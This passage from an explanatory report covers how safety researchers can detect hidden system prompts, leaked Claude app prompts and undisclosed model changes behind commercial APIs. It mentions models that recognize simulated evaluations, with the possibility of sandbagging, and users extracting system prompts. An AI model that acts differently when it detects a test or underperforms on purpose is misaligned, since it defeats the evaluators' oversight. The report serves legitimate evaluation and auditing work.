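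Restricted models are harder to study because users can have different levels of access. Claude Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's life sciences program would give participants a Mythos-class model instead, but the company has only begun to enroll them. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a cybersecurity model, on February 1, 2027, and recommends that customers move to the most capable cyber model available to them. Two groups that used the same model in January could therefore be using different ones in February, depending on what OpenAI has approved them for.

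OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. If those tests relied on special access, university researchers could not repeat them with a standard API account.

### Legal protection for outside testing

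Safety researchers can also lose access because they often send harmful requests on purpose, which a company may treat as violations of its rules. OpenAI tells participants in its research program that its usage policies still apply to them. If it suspends a researcher's account by mistake, the researcher has to appeal through the help center.

A group of academics has asked companies to adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the original proposal assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

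*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, points out that ordinary contract terms can also deter outside testers if companies read bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly. Many of the methods in this field involve thousands of automated requests. The paper asks companies to rule out legal action unless they have evidence that a researcher broke the rules for testing.

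In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The exemptions matter because researchers probably face account suspensions more often than lawsuits. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the promise.

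Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. Their existing rules give outsiders less freedom than the proposals would. OpenAI selects members of its testing network from applicants and decides what they work on. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic protects good-faith security research whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability. It supports researchers' right to publish their findings but wants to coordinate the timing. A study of how often Claude flatters or deceives users might not be protected, because it would measure a tendency and may find no specific vulnerability to report.

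Anthropic and Google were among the organizations consulted on a more modest effort, FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets a researcher send one report of a flaw to every company it affects. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). FLARE-AI makes flaws easier to report, but researchers who use it still depend on each company's terms for legal protection.

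## System prompts that users found for themselves

Researchers can sometimes learn what a company adds to their requests without its cooperation. Since 2024, users of OpenAI's API have repeatedly found signs that their requests included text they had not written, and others have published what appear to be the full instructions for the Claude apps.

### The GPT-5 API prompt

*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that Willison ran on August 15, 2025, about a week after OpenAI released the model. He sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API, and it returned the correct date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A model's weights contain no clock, and Willison had not supplied the date, so it must have come from OpenAI's systems. The French answer also showed that a developer's system prompt did not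 replace the text OpenAI had added. The test is convincing because it doesn't rely on the model's description of its own instructions.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, had recovered a longer text. It described GPT-5 as an assistant accessed through an API and set its "oververbosity", the default length of its answers, to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not reproduce the text but thought it was probably accurate, because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, it gave a value of about 3 out of 10. This is weak support, since he supplied the unusual word in his question and a model that tends to write short answers might give a low number anyway.

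A second copy provides better evidence. In *TO OPENAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted text with the same date, August 15. Its description of the assistant matches Hughes's word for word until his copy breaks off mid-sentence. The forum copy finishes the sentence and continues with an instruction to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone explicitly asks for them. Another developer in the thread complained that GPT-5 would not produce code blocks without a special system prompt, which is consistent with that instruction.

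The two copies may not be independent, because either user could have seen the other's. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 on messages in this format, in which case the model could recite a typical example instead of the text it received. For these reasons, the formatting and verbosity rules are only probable, though the added date is close to certain.

### What OpenAI has documented

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in 2024. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI employee confirmed that the company appended a sentence about the model's knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message. The employee said that without it, the model was more likely to make mistakes about the previous year's events. The employee also called the lack of documentation "a miss" and promised to suggest a page listing any such changes. About a year later,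 Willison was still asking for official documentation of everything OpenAI feeds into the model.

Users had noticed the GPT-4o mini sentence before OpenAI confirmed it. In the same thread, one of them sent a four-token message, and the model replied that its knowledge ran up to October 2023. The API reported 11 input tokens, the same number that the user's software had sent, including formatting. OpenAI had evidently left its own sentence out of the count, so a normal token count does not prove that a company has added nothing.

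By 2026, OpenAI was telling developers in *Using GPT-5.5* that the model already has the current date in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), so they can leave it out of their prompts. *Using GPT-5.5* does not explain how the model gets the date or mention any default text on formatting. It does describe a verbosity setting, which might work by changing the number that Hughes found.

It is unclear whether the GPT-6 models receive similar text. OpenAI mentions no added date or default style instructions in its guide to GPT-6 or in *Using GPT-6.2*. This is weak evidence that the models receive none, because OpenAI had not documented the GPT-5 text when users found it. Researchers can check for the date by repeating Willison's test, but a formatting rule is harder to detect because training could produce the same style.

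The GPT-6.2 guide does disclose another change to what the model reads. Starting with GPT-6.2, the Responses API places text from the top-level instructions field after the rest of the input. Researchers who send an identical request to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore give the two models the same words in different orders. They can avoid this by putting the instructions in a developer message at the start of the input.

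### How a real date exposes a simulation

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, complained about GPT-5's date in *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*. One test was supposed to begin on August 10, 2026, but GPT-5 mini's reasoning mentioned a "system date" of September 17, 2025, and included the possibility of asking whether to simulate starting from the 2026 date. Other reasoning that Andon Labs quoted said that the simulation appeared simplified and mentioned a $2 daily fee to be deducted.

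Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break in real use. Andon Labs' examples show that GPT-5 mini recognized a simulation, but not that it acted differently as a result. A researcher could test for that by running the same scenario twice, once starting on the real date and once starting a year later, and comparing the model's actions.

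One commenter asked why Andon Labs didn't use the current date. The company replied that it needed to repeat the same test on later models. A past date would not work either, because newer models may know about events after it. Andon Labs had therefore chosen a future date, which worked until OpenAI began to supply the real one. The added date also changes the model's input every day, so trials run before and after midnight UTC are not quite identical.

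An OpenAI employee asked whether a setting to override the date would help, and promised to consider it seriously. The employee mainly worried that many small options would together make the API confusing. When Andon Labs asked again, the answer was "Unfortunately not soon", although the API team was mostly in favor. OpenAI's changelog entries from June to early November 2026 list no such setting, although its time reminders for agents are optional.

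Andon Labs wrote that no other provider gave its API models the date. In the Claude app, however, the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a placeholder for the current date and time, as Willison noted. A simulation in the app could have the same problem, but because the prompt is published, researchers can learn about it before they start.

### Later reports of injected dates

*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a scheduling test from February 2026. The prompt included search results from February 6, so the developer told four models to act as though it were that day. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, and its response said that a system message gave this date and took priority over the developer's instruction.

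One answer from each model is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but GPT-5 mini's explanation fits OpenAI's stated rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes "system" instructions among those that developers and users cannot override. GPT-5.2 may have received no date, or it may have given the developer's date priority. Either way, a researcher who ran the same simulation on both models might find that only GPT-5 mini detected it.

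A reply in the thread quoted what appeared to be GPT-5.2's default instructions, including a rule to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the text is real, a study of flattery that left the system prompt empty would have tested GPT-5.2 under an instruction not to flatter. The passage on verbosity closely matches the one Hughes recovered six months earlier, which makes the text more credible, but this user is the only source for the rule on flattery. According to the recovered text, developers can override these defaults. Researchers still could not remove them, so they could not test how the model behaves when it has never been given the rule.

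In August 2026 another developer isolated the effect of a single tool, as reported in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. It was the evening of August 13 in Bogotá and already August 14 in UTC. The developer gave GPT-5.6 Luna the local date and asked what day it was. The model answered correctly, and the API counted 61 input tokens. With OpenAI's web search tool attached, the same request came to 4,497 input tokens and the model answered August 14, even though it never used the tool. The developer tried seven ways to correct the date, including a firmer instruction and the tool's time zone setting, and none worked.

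If a study compares an agent with and without web search, the agent with web search may therefore also receive more than 4,400 tokens of OpenAI's text, even in trials where it never searches. Researchers could reduce the problem by attaching the tool in both conditions and telling the agent not to use it in one of them.

### How system prompts change safety scores

None of these users measured how the added text affected a safety behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports such a measurement for a much longer prompt. Anthropic tested the model on the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with a near-final version of the app's prompt. It ran both tests without its production safety classifiers, so they cannot explain the difference. Other features of the app might have contributed, but Anthropic credits the system prompt.

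One test used single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. In another, a Claude model played the user in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often each model responded safely.

| Model | Single harmful requests, API | Single harmful requests, claude.ai | Suicide and self-harm conversations, API | Suicide and self-harm conversations, claude.ai |
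|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 58% | 100% |

With the app's prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers to single requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The prompt also moved it from the least safe of the four models on the API to practically tied with Fable 5 for safest in the app. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from none on the API to 0.34% in the app.

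The results for suicide and self-harm are less precise. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 14 points for the 60% figure. If this is an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the number of conversations was about

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times 0.60\times 0.40}{0.14^2}\approx 47$$

The 94% figure has a margin of error of 7 points, which suggests a similar number of conversations. The improvement is then 34 points, plus or minus about 16. The uncertainty is probably larger if several conversations came from the same scenario, as in Anthropic's test of influence operations, which used 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. In conversations about child safety, the share of appropriate responses rose from 84% to 100%, and the same calculation suggests about 140 conversations on the API.

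On the API, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but then gave details on how to inject more safely. It did better in the app, and the drug guidance in the app's published prompt may partly explain why.

A system prompt's effect depends on its content and on the rest of the system. The shorter text that users found in OpenAI's API would probably affect refusals less than Anthropic's app prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions. A system prompt can also make little difference if a filter blocks requests first, as may have happened in RefusalBench.

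### The leaked Claude app prompts

Outside researchers who wanted to reproduce Anthropic's claude.ai results would need the same prompt, and the published core may not be enough, because the leaked versions are far longer. PaperAgent's *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents* describes a leaked Fable 5 prompt of 1,585 lines and about 120 kilobytes, or roughly 120,000 characters. At about four characters per token, that is some 30,000 tokens of instructions before the user's first message.

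Much of the additional text concerns what Claude can do in the app. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, counts 22 tool definitions. PaperAgent also lists rules for files, stored data, outside services, web search and copyright. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* contrasts the short published core with a full version that covers memory, tools and artifacts (documents or small programs that Claude creates for the user).

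A leaked prompt for Fable 5.1 appeared within hours of the model's release on September 1, 2026. It is 269 kilobytes long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, an article by the security vendor Penligent. That is more than twice as long as the Fable 5 leak, but Anthropic did not necessarily double its instructions. The text in a chat depends on which features are on, so the two leaks may come from different settings.

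The published and leaked prompts for Fable 5.1 both cover Anthropic's products and the relationship between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The leaked text adds sections on memory, search, file creation and connected tools, largely the same ones that Fable 5.1 described when Willison questioned it. The leaked text and Willison's account may both come from the model's output, but they are evidence from separate chats. The published Fable 5 prompt mentions the end_conversation tool, so Claude must have received a definition of that tool from somewhere.

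Because both texts are public, researchers can use a file-comparison tool to measure how much of the published core appears in the leak. A long match would show that the model had not invented the whole text. Fable 5.1 could hardly have memorized a September prompt, since its training data ends in June. But a hoaxer could copy the core from Anthropic's website and make up the rest, so a match would not show that the unpublished sections are genuine.

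Those sections need separate checks. If several people independently recover the same long passage, the model probably didn't invent it, because made-up instructions will usually be worded differently each time. Researchers could get stronger evidence by testing an odd rule that appears only in the leaked text. They would check whether Claude follows the rule in the app, but on the API only once they add it to their requests. A successful test would still show only that the rule was probably present in the chats they tested, since another user might have different features turned on.

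Anthropic could settle the question by confirming or correcting the leaked text. According to Penligent, the company does not consider merely getting Claude to reveal its system prompt a cybersecurity risk, and notes that it publishes prompts itself.

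## Statistical tests that detect undisclosed changes

Users found the added text described above because it had visible effects, such as a wrong date in a simulation. The effects of quantizing a model or slightly updating its weights are usually impossible to spot in a single answer, but researchers can often detect such changes by collecting many answers and testing whether their distribution has shifted. Some tests compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. Others compare the API with a trusted copy of the advertised model to check whether a hosting company or reseller has substituted a cheaper model.

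### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored on the same eight tasks, including math problems, sensitive questions and code. In the most striking result, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

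According to AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, every number in the test was prime, and GPT-4 had gone from almost always guessing "prime" to almost always guessing "composite". On such a test, always answering "prime" gets a perfect score and always answering "composite" gets zero, even though neither requires checking whether a number is prime. Many readers had taken the drop in score to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable.

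A revised version of the study added 500 composite numbers. On this mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 provided in March in answers averaging 638 characters, but its June answers averaged only 4 characters. When Chen and colleagues removed the request for reasoning, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Most of the 33-point drop therefore came from a change in GPT-4's response to one instruction.

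In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence of lost capability and said that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capabilities. This matters for safety research because a model that stops showing a dangerous skill on one set of prompts may still have it.

The study did not uncover a hidden change, because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots. Running benchmarks often enough to catch an unannounced change is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

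### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers themselves instead of their scores. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to two systems, P and Q. P might be a local copy of an open-weight model and Q a hosting company's API, or they might be the same API in different months. The auditor then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

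$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\bar k(P,P)+\bar k(Q,Q)-2\,\bar k(P,Q)$$

Each $\bar k$ is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, with both from P, both from Q, or one from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. If P and Q are identical, answers from different systems resemble each other as much as answers from the same system, and the estimate is close to zero.

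Suppose an auditor asks a model twice in March to describe the weather in four words and gets "sunny and warm today" and "sunny and mild today". In June the answers are "cloudy and cool today" and "cloudy and mild today". If each word counts as one token, the two March answers match in three positions, and so do the two June answers. Comparing each March answer with each June answer gives 2, 2, 2 and 3 matches, an average of 2.25. The estimate is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.25 = 1.5.

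To find out whether 1.5 is unusually large, the auditor runs a permutation test, shuffling the "March" and "June" labels and recalculating the estimate. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give estimates of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The real grouping gives the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so the auditor needs far more answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with 10 answers each in their simulations. The test's median power, meaning the share of real changes it detects, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open-weight models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did much worse when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on code, the test detected the change more than half the time using Wikipedia-style text, even after one pass through the training data.

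They then audited 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one model offered by one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints failed, and no single audit cost more than 93 cents. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks AI and Together AI, disclosed optimizations that change a model's outputs. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers did not share the results with the company before publication.

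*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results for the same test. When quantized versions replaced smaller models, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than chance. The MMD could also be large between copies of the same model running on different inference software, even at a reputable host. A failed test is therefore evidence of a difference in outputs, which the company may not have intended or noticed.

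### Log probability tracking

Log probabilities reveal more than the text of an answer, but they fluctuate between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by averaging. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. After repeating this in two periods, they calculate

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

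where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.05, then $S$ = (0.12 + 0.15)/2 = 0.135. A permutation test shows whether noise alone could explain a value that large.

Chauvin and colleagues measured sensitivity by altering five small open-weight models in 58 ways each. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

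| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

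The 37 suspected changes mentioned in the first section came from hourly requests. At the usual 5% significance level, a year of hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms per model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore flagged a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above the model's recent average and large in absolute terms. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

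The monitoring found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is some of the best outside evidence that OpenAI kept its models stable in the second half of 2025. It is weak evidence about safety filters, however, because the prompt, the letter "x", is harmless.

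### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved almost the same sensitivity without log probabilities. Their method, B3IT, relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have practically the same score. If the scores differ by $\delta$, the formula from the first section gives the leading token a probability of

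$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

when only these two tokens matter. A tie gives 50%. Suppose an update to the model opens a gap of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises to only 50.5%, and a researcher would need nearly 40,000 answers to measure such a small shift reliably. At a temperature of 0.005, it jumps to 98%, and a handful of answers is enough. If the prompt has one clear favorite instead of a tie, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the model gives the same answer before and after a small update.

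Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the normal fluctuations of a busy server make them common enough to find. The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to establish a baseline.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the baseline.

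Three answers per prompt can be enough when a check uses five prompts. With two tied tokens, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but it will do so for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. A model whose ties have broken will usually give three identical answers to every prompt.

On altered open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost.

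Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs for 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion on January 29, 2026. This match is rare independent confirmation that such a test found a real change. Two more changes, both in a DeepSeek model at other hosts, may reflect a similar swap. The other five remain unexplained.

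### A test that looks like ordinary use

A dishonest host could evade monitoring by recognizing the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using questions from real users and sending each one to the API only once.

The auditor also generates 100 answers to each question with a local copy of the model. The local copy then scores these and the API's answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were. The auditor records the API answer's rank among the local ones as a percentile. If both systems run the same model, these percentiles will be spread evenly, with about 10 out of 100 in each tenth of the range. If 30 out of 100 fall in the tenth with the least likely wording, the systems differ in some way. A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises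 test, measures how uneven the spread is.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test by secretly replacing a share of a model's answers, from none to all, and averaging each test's power (its chance of detecting the change) over that range. When the replacements came from a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21%. For a 4-bit Llama model, they were nearly equal, at 64% and 63%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of the Gemma and Mistral models. The rank test did much better at detecting hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safety training, averaging between 86% and 90%.

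The MMD test can raise a false alarm over a difference as small as a missing space. It flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face in every trial because the API left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

### False alarms about honest companies

A missing space is easy to fix once noticed, but added instructions are harder to see. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a company serves the right model with a system prompt that the auditor does not know about. It compared each of five small open-weight models with itself after adding a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, so every alarm about a substituted model was false.

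| Test | False alarms in 15 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 (67%) |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 (53%) |
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |

The single space alone caused model equality testing to flag three of the five models. Fifteen comparisons are too few to establish exact rates, but the gap between AgentProv and the other two is large.

AgentProv tests which tools a model chooses instead of how it words its answers, because an added prompt often changes the wording but seldom the choice of tool. The auditor gives the model 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar services. The auditor runs each task 50 times, for a total of 1,000 requests, and compares the model's choices with those of a trusted copy. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the study. A full audit costs less than $1.

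Wang and colleagues also applied the tests to nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. Model equality testing flagged eight, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent, which suggests hidden prompts, but nobody outside the companies knows which endpoints were flagged correctly.

An alarm caused by an added prompt is a false alarm only if the auditor wants to know whether the company swapped the model. A safety researcher may also need to know about the prompt, since the Claude app's prompt greatly changed Claude Fable 5.1's safety scores. For that researcher, AgentProv's tolerance of added prompts is a disadvantage.

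Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, dealt with false alarms by asking whether any legitimate configuration of the model could explain the answers. Their test also uses a local copy, which gives each answer the score

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy assigned to it. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position under the copy's probabilities. A typical answer scores near 0, and a score above 3 is very unusual.

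The auditor chooses the temperature $T$ that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the answers together, such as a different temperature or a default system prompt. A few answers written by a cheaper model will still stand out. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with a threshold based on local runs under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setup the threshold was 7, so at least 8 unusual answers out of 200 would trigger an alarm.

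Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 endpoints they judged honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 scenarios. An audit cost less than 16 cents and also required two to eight minutes on a local AI chip. Model equality testing and the rank test, adjusted to tolerate the same configurations, never detected the main 10% substitutions in the short-answer trials.

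The result depends on which configurations the auditor considers legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out penalties, which discourage a model from repeating itself, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one setup. In one scenario with long answers, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, the test caught the substitution no more than 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers.

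### Tests for closed models

Researchers cannot run API-TAIL or the rank test on closed models such as Claude and GPT, because both tests require the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of resellers of closed models, using only the text that the models return. The test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or color from a list, a model favors certain options, and these differ from model to model.

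The auditor first asks the official API five such questions 1,000 times each and stores the answers as a fingerprint. To run an audit, the auditor then asks the reseller each question 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance, and a formula combines the five results into one.

The researchers tried this with 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of an advertised model and a substitute. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and a fingerprint cost between 6 and 96 cents.

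Changes in settings also triggered alarms. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but GPT-6 Sol and two other models often failed. With larger changes, such as a persona or a long added context, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish a substituted model from other changes in the service.

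Safety researchers usually test the official API, so they have no more authoritative version to compare it with. They could instead store a fingerprint at the start of their research and audit the API against it later. For GPT-6 Sol, the fingerprint would cost 69 cents and each audit 3.5 cents. The fingerprinting study turned reasoning off or down wherever it could, so a model that always reasons would probably cost more to test.

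The table shows what each test requires.

| Test | What the API has to return | Temperature control | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Not needed if both samples use the same settings | A trusted copy or earlier answers |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | Not needed | Earlier measurements |
| B3IT | Text, including the first token | Needed, at or near zero | Earlier answers |
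| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | Has to match the local copy | A local copy |
| AgentProv | Tool calls | Not needed if both samples use the same settings | A trusted copy or the official API |
| API-TAIL | Text | Not needed | A local copy |
| Choice fingerprints (Miao and colleagues) | Text | Not needed if both samples use the same settings | The official API, or an earlier fingerprint |

GPT-6 Astra is a closed model that offers neither log probabilities nor a temperature setting, which rules out the two most sensitive methods, log probability tracking and B3IT. Researchers can still use model equality testing, AgentProv and choice fingerprints if they have an earlier sample. Hidden reasoning is also a problem for B3IT, which depends on the first token the model writes. B3IT failed on two Amazon endpoints because the API concealed the reasoning before the answer.

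### What an alarm leaves unexplained

An alarm shows that the output distribution has changed, but the cause could be any of the six inputs in the first section's formula. Researchers can sometimes narrow down the cause by combining tests. If the wording of the answers has shifted but the choice of tools has not, an added prompt is more likely than a new model. This is only a clue, and even strong evidence of a change may not reveal its cause, as in Himmelreich's trolley-problem experiment.

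These tests can also miss changes to a safety classifier, because most of them use harmless prompts, such as a Wikipedia paragraph or a request to pick a color, which would never reach the classifier's threshold. A researcher who studies refusals should therefore include some prompts from the study in the regular checks. Model equality testing is well suited to this because it works with any set of prompts, although a prompt that the classifier always blocks will reveal a change only when the blocking stops.

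A comparison with the past also requires a sample from before the change, so someone who first suspects a change in June cannot go back and collect answers from March. Even a perfect match with March shows only that the service has stayed the same, not that it was running the advertised model in March.

### Verification with the company's help

A company could provide much stronger evidence by having its hardware vouch for the software. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing model APIs, cites *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* as representative of this approach. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the operator of the server is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The check itself is called attestation and would work roughly as follows:

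1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the means to verify its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the protected area computes a hash of the inference software and of the file with the weights. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
3. The researcher sends a random number. The chip signs a report with that number, the hashes and an encryption key for the session.
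4. The researcher verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those the company has published or with an earlier report.

The random number shows that the report is new. The encryption key ties it to the conversation, so the company cannot attest one server and answer from another. If the report is valid and the hashes match those from March, the researcher knows that the same weights and software are running in June. Unlike a statistical test, attestation can show which part has changed. If the company hashes the weights, inference code, added prompts and classifiers separately, a new hash for the classifiers alone shows that only they changed, but not how.

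The guarantee covers only what the company includes in the report. A router or filter on another machine could change without affecting the hashes. A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the file contains the model the company has described or that the model is safe. Someone with access to the weights, such as a government evaluator, would have to confirm that once. The researcher also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the protected hardware could allow false reports.

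Computing the hashes should not take long. The trillion-weight model in the previous section's example takes up 2 terabytes. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing it would take about 17 minutes each time the company loads the model, or less if several processors share the work. Encrypting data as it moves between chips adds continuing overhead that depends on the hardware. The engineering may be a larger obstacle, because the company would have to run its whole service inside protected hardware and publish new hashes after every routine update.

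Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip, because the company proves mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer. They are still too slow for everyday use. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. According to the study of log probability tracking, a later system takes several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion weights. *IMMACULATE* also uses proofs, and aims to place little burden on honest companies and keep their models confidential. It points out that proofs could reveal whether a company has overstated the number of tokens it bills for, which no test of the answers can do.

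*DiFR* (2025) describes a simpler check that uses the seed that determines the model's random choices. An auditor who has the same weights repeats the request with the same seed and checks whether the tokens match, allowing for rounding differences. This tests individual answers instead of a whole distribution. For closed models, only the company or someone it trusts with the weights could run the check.

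## Incidents in which companies explained a change afterwards

When users or statistical tests suggest that a model has changed, usually only the company can confirm the cause. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published explanations after complaints about their models. These explanations include dates and causes that outsiders could not have worked out, and researchers can use them to decide which old results to recheck.

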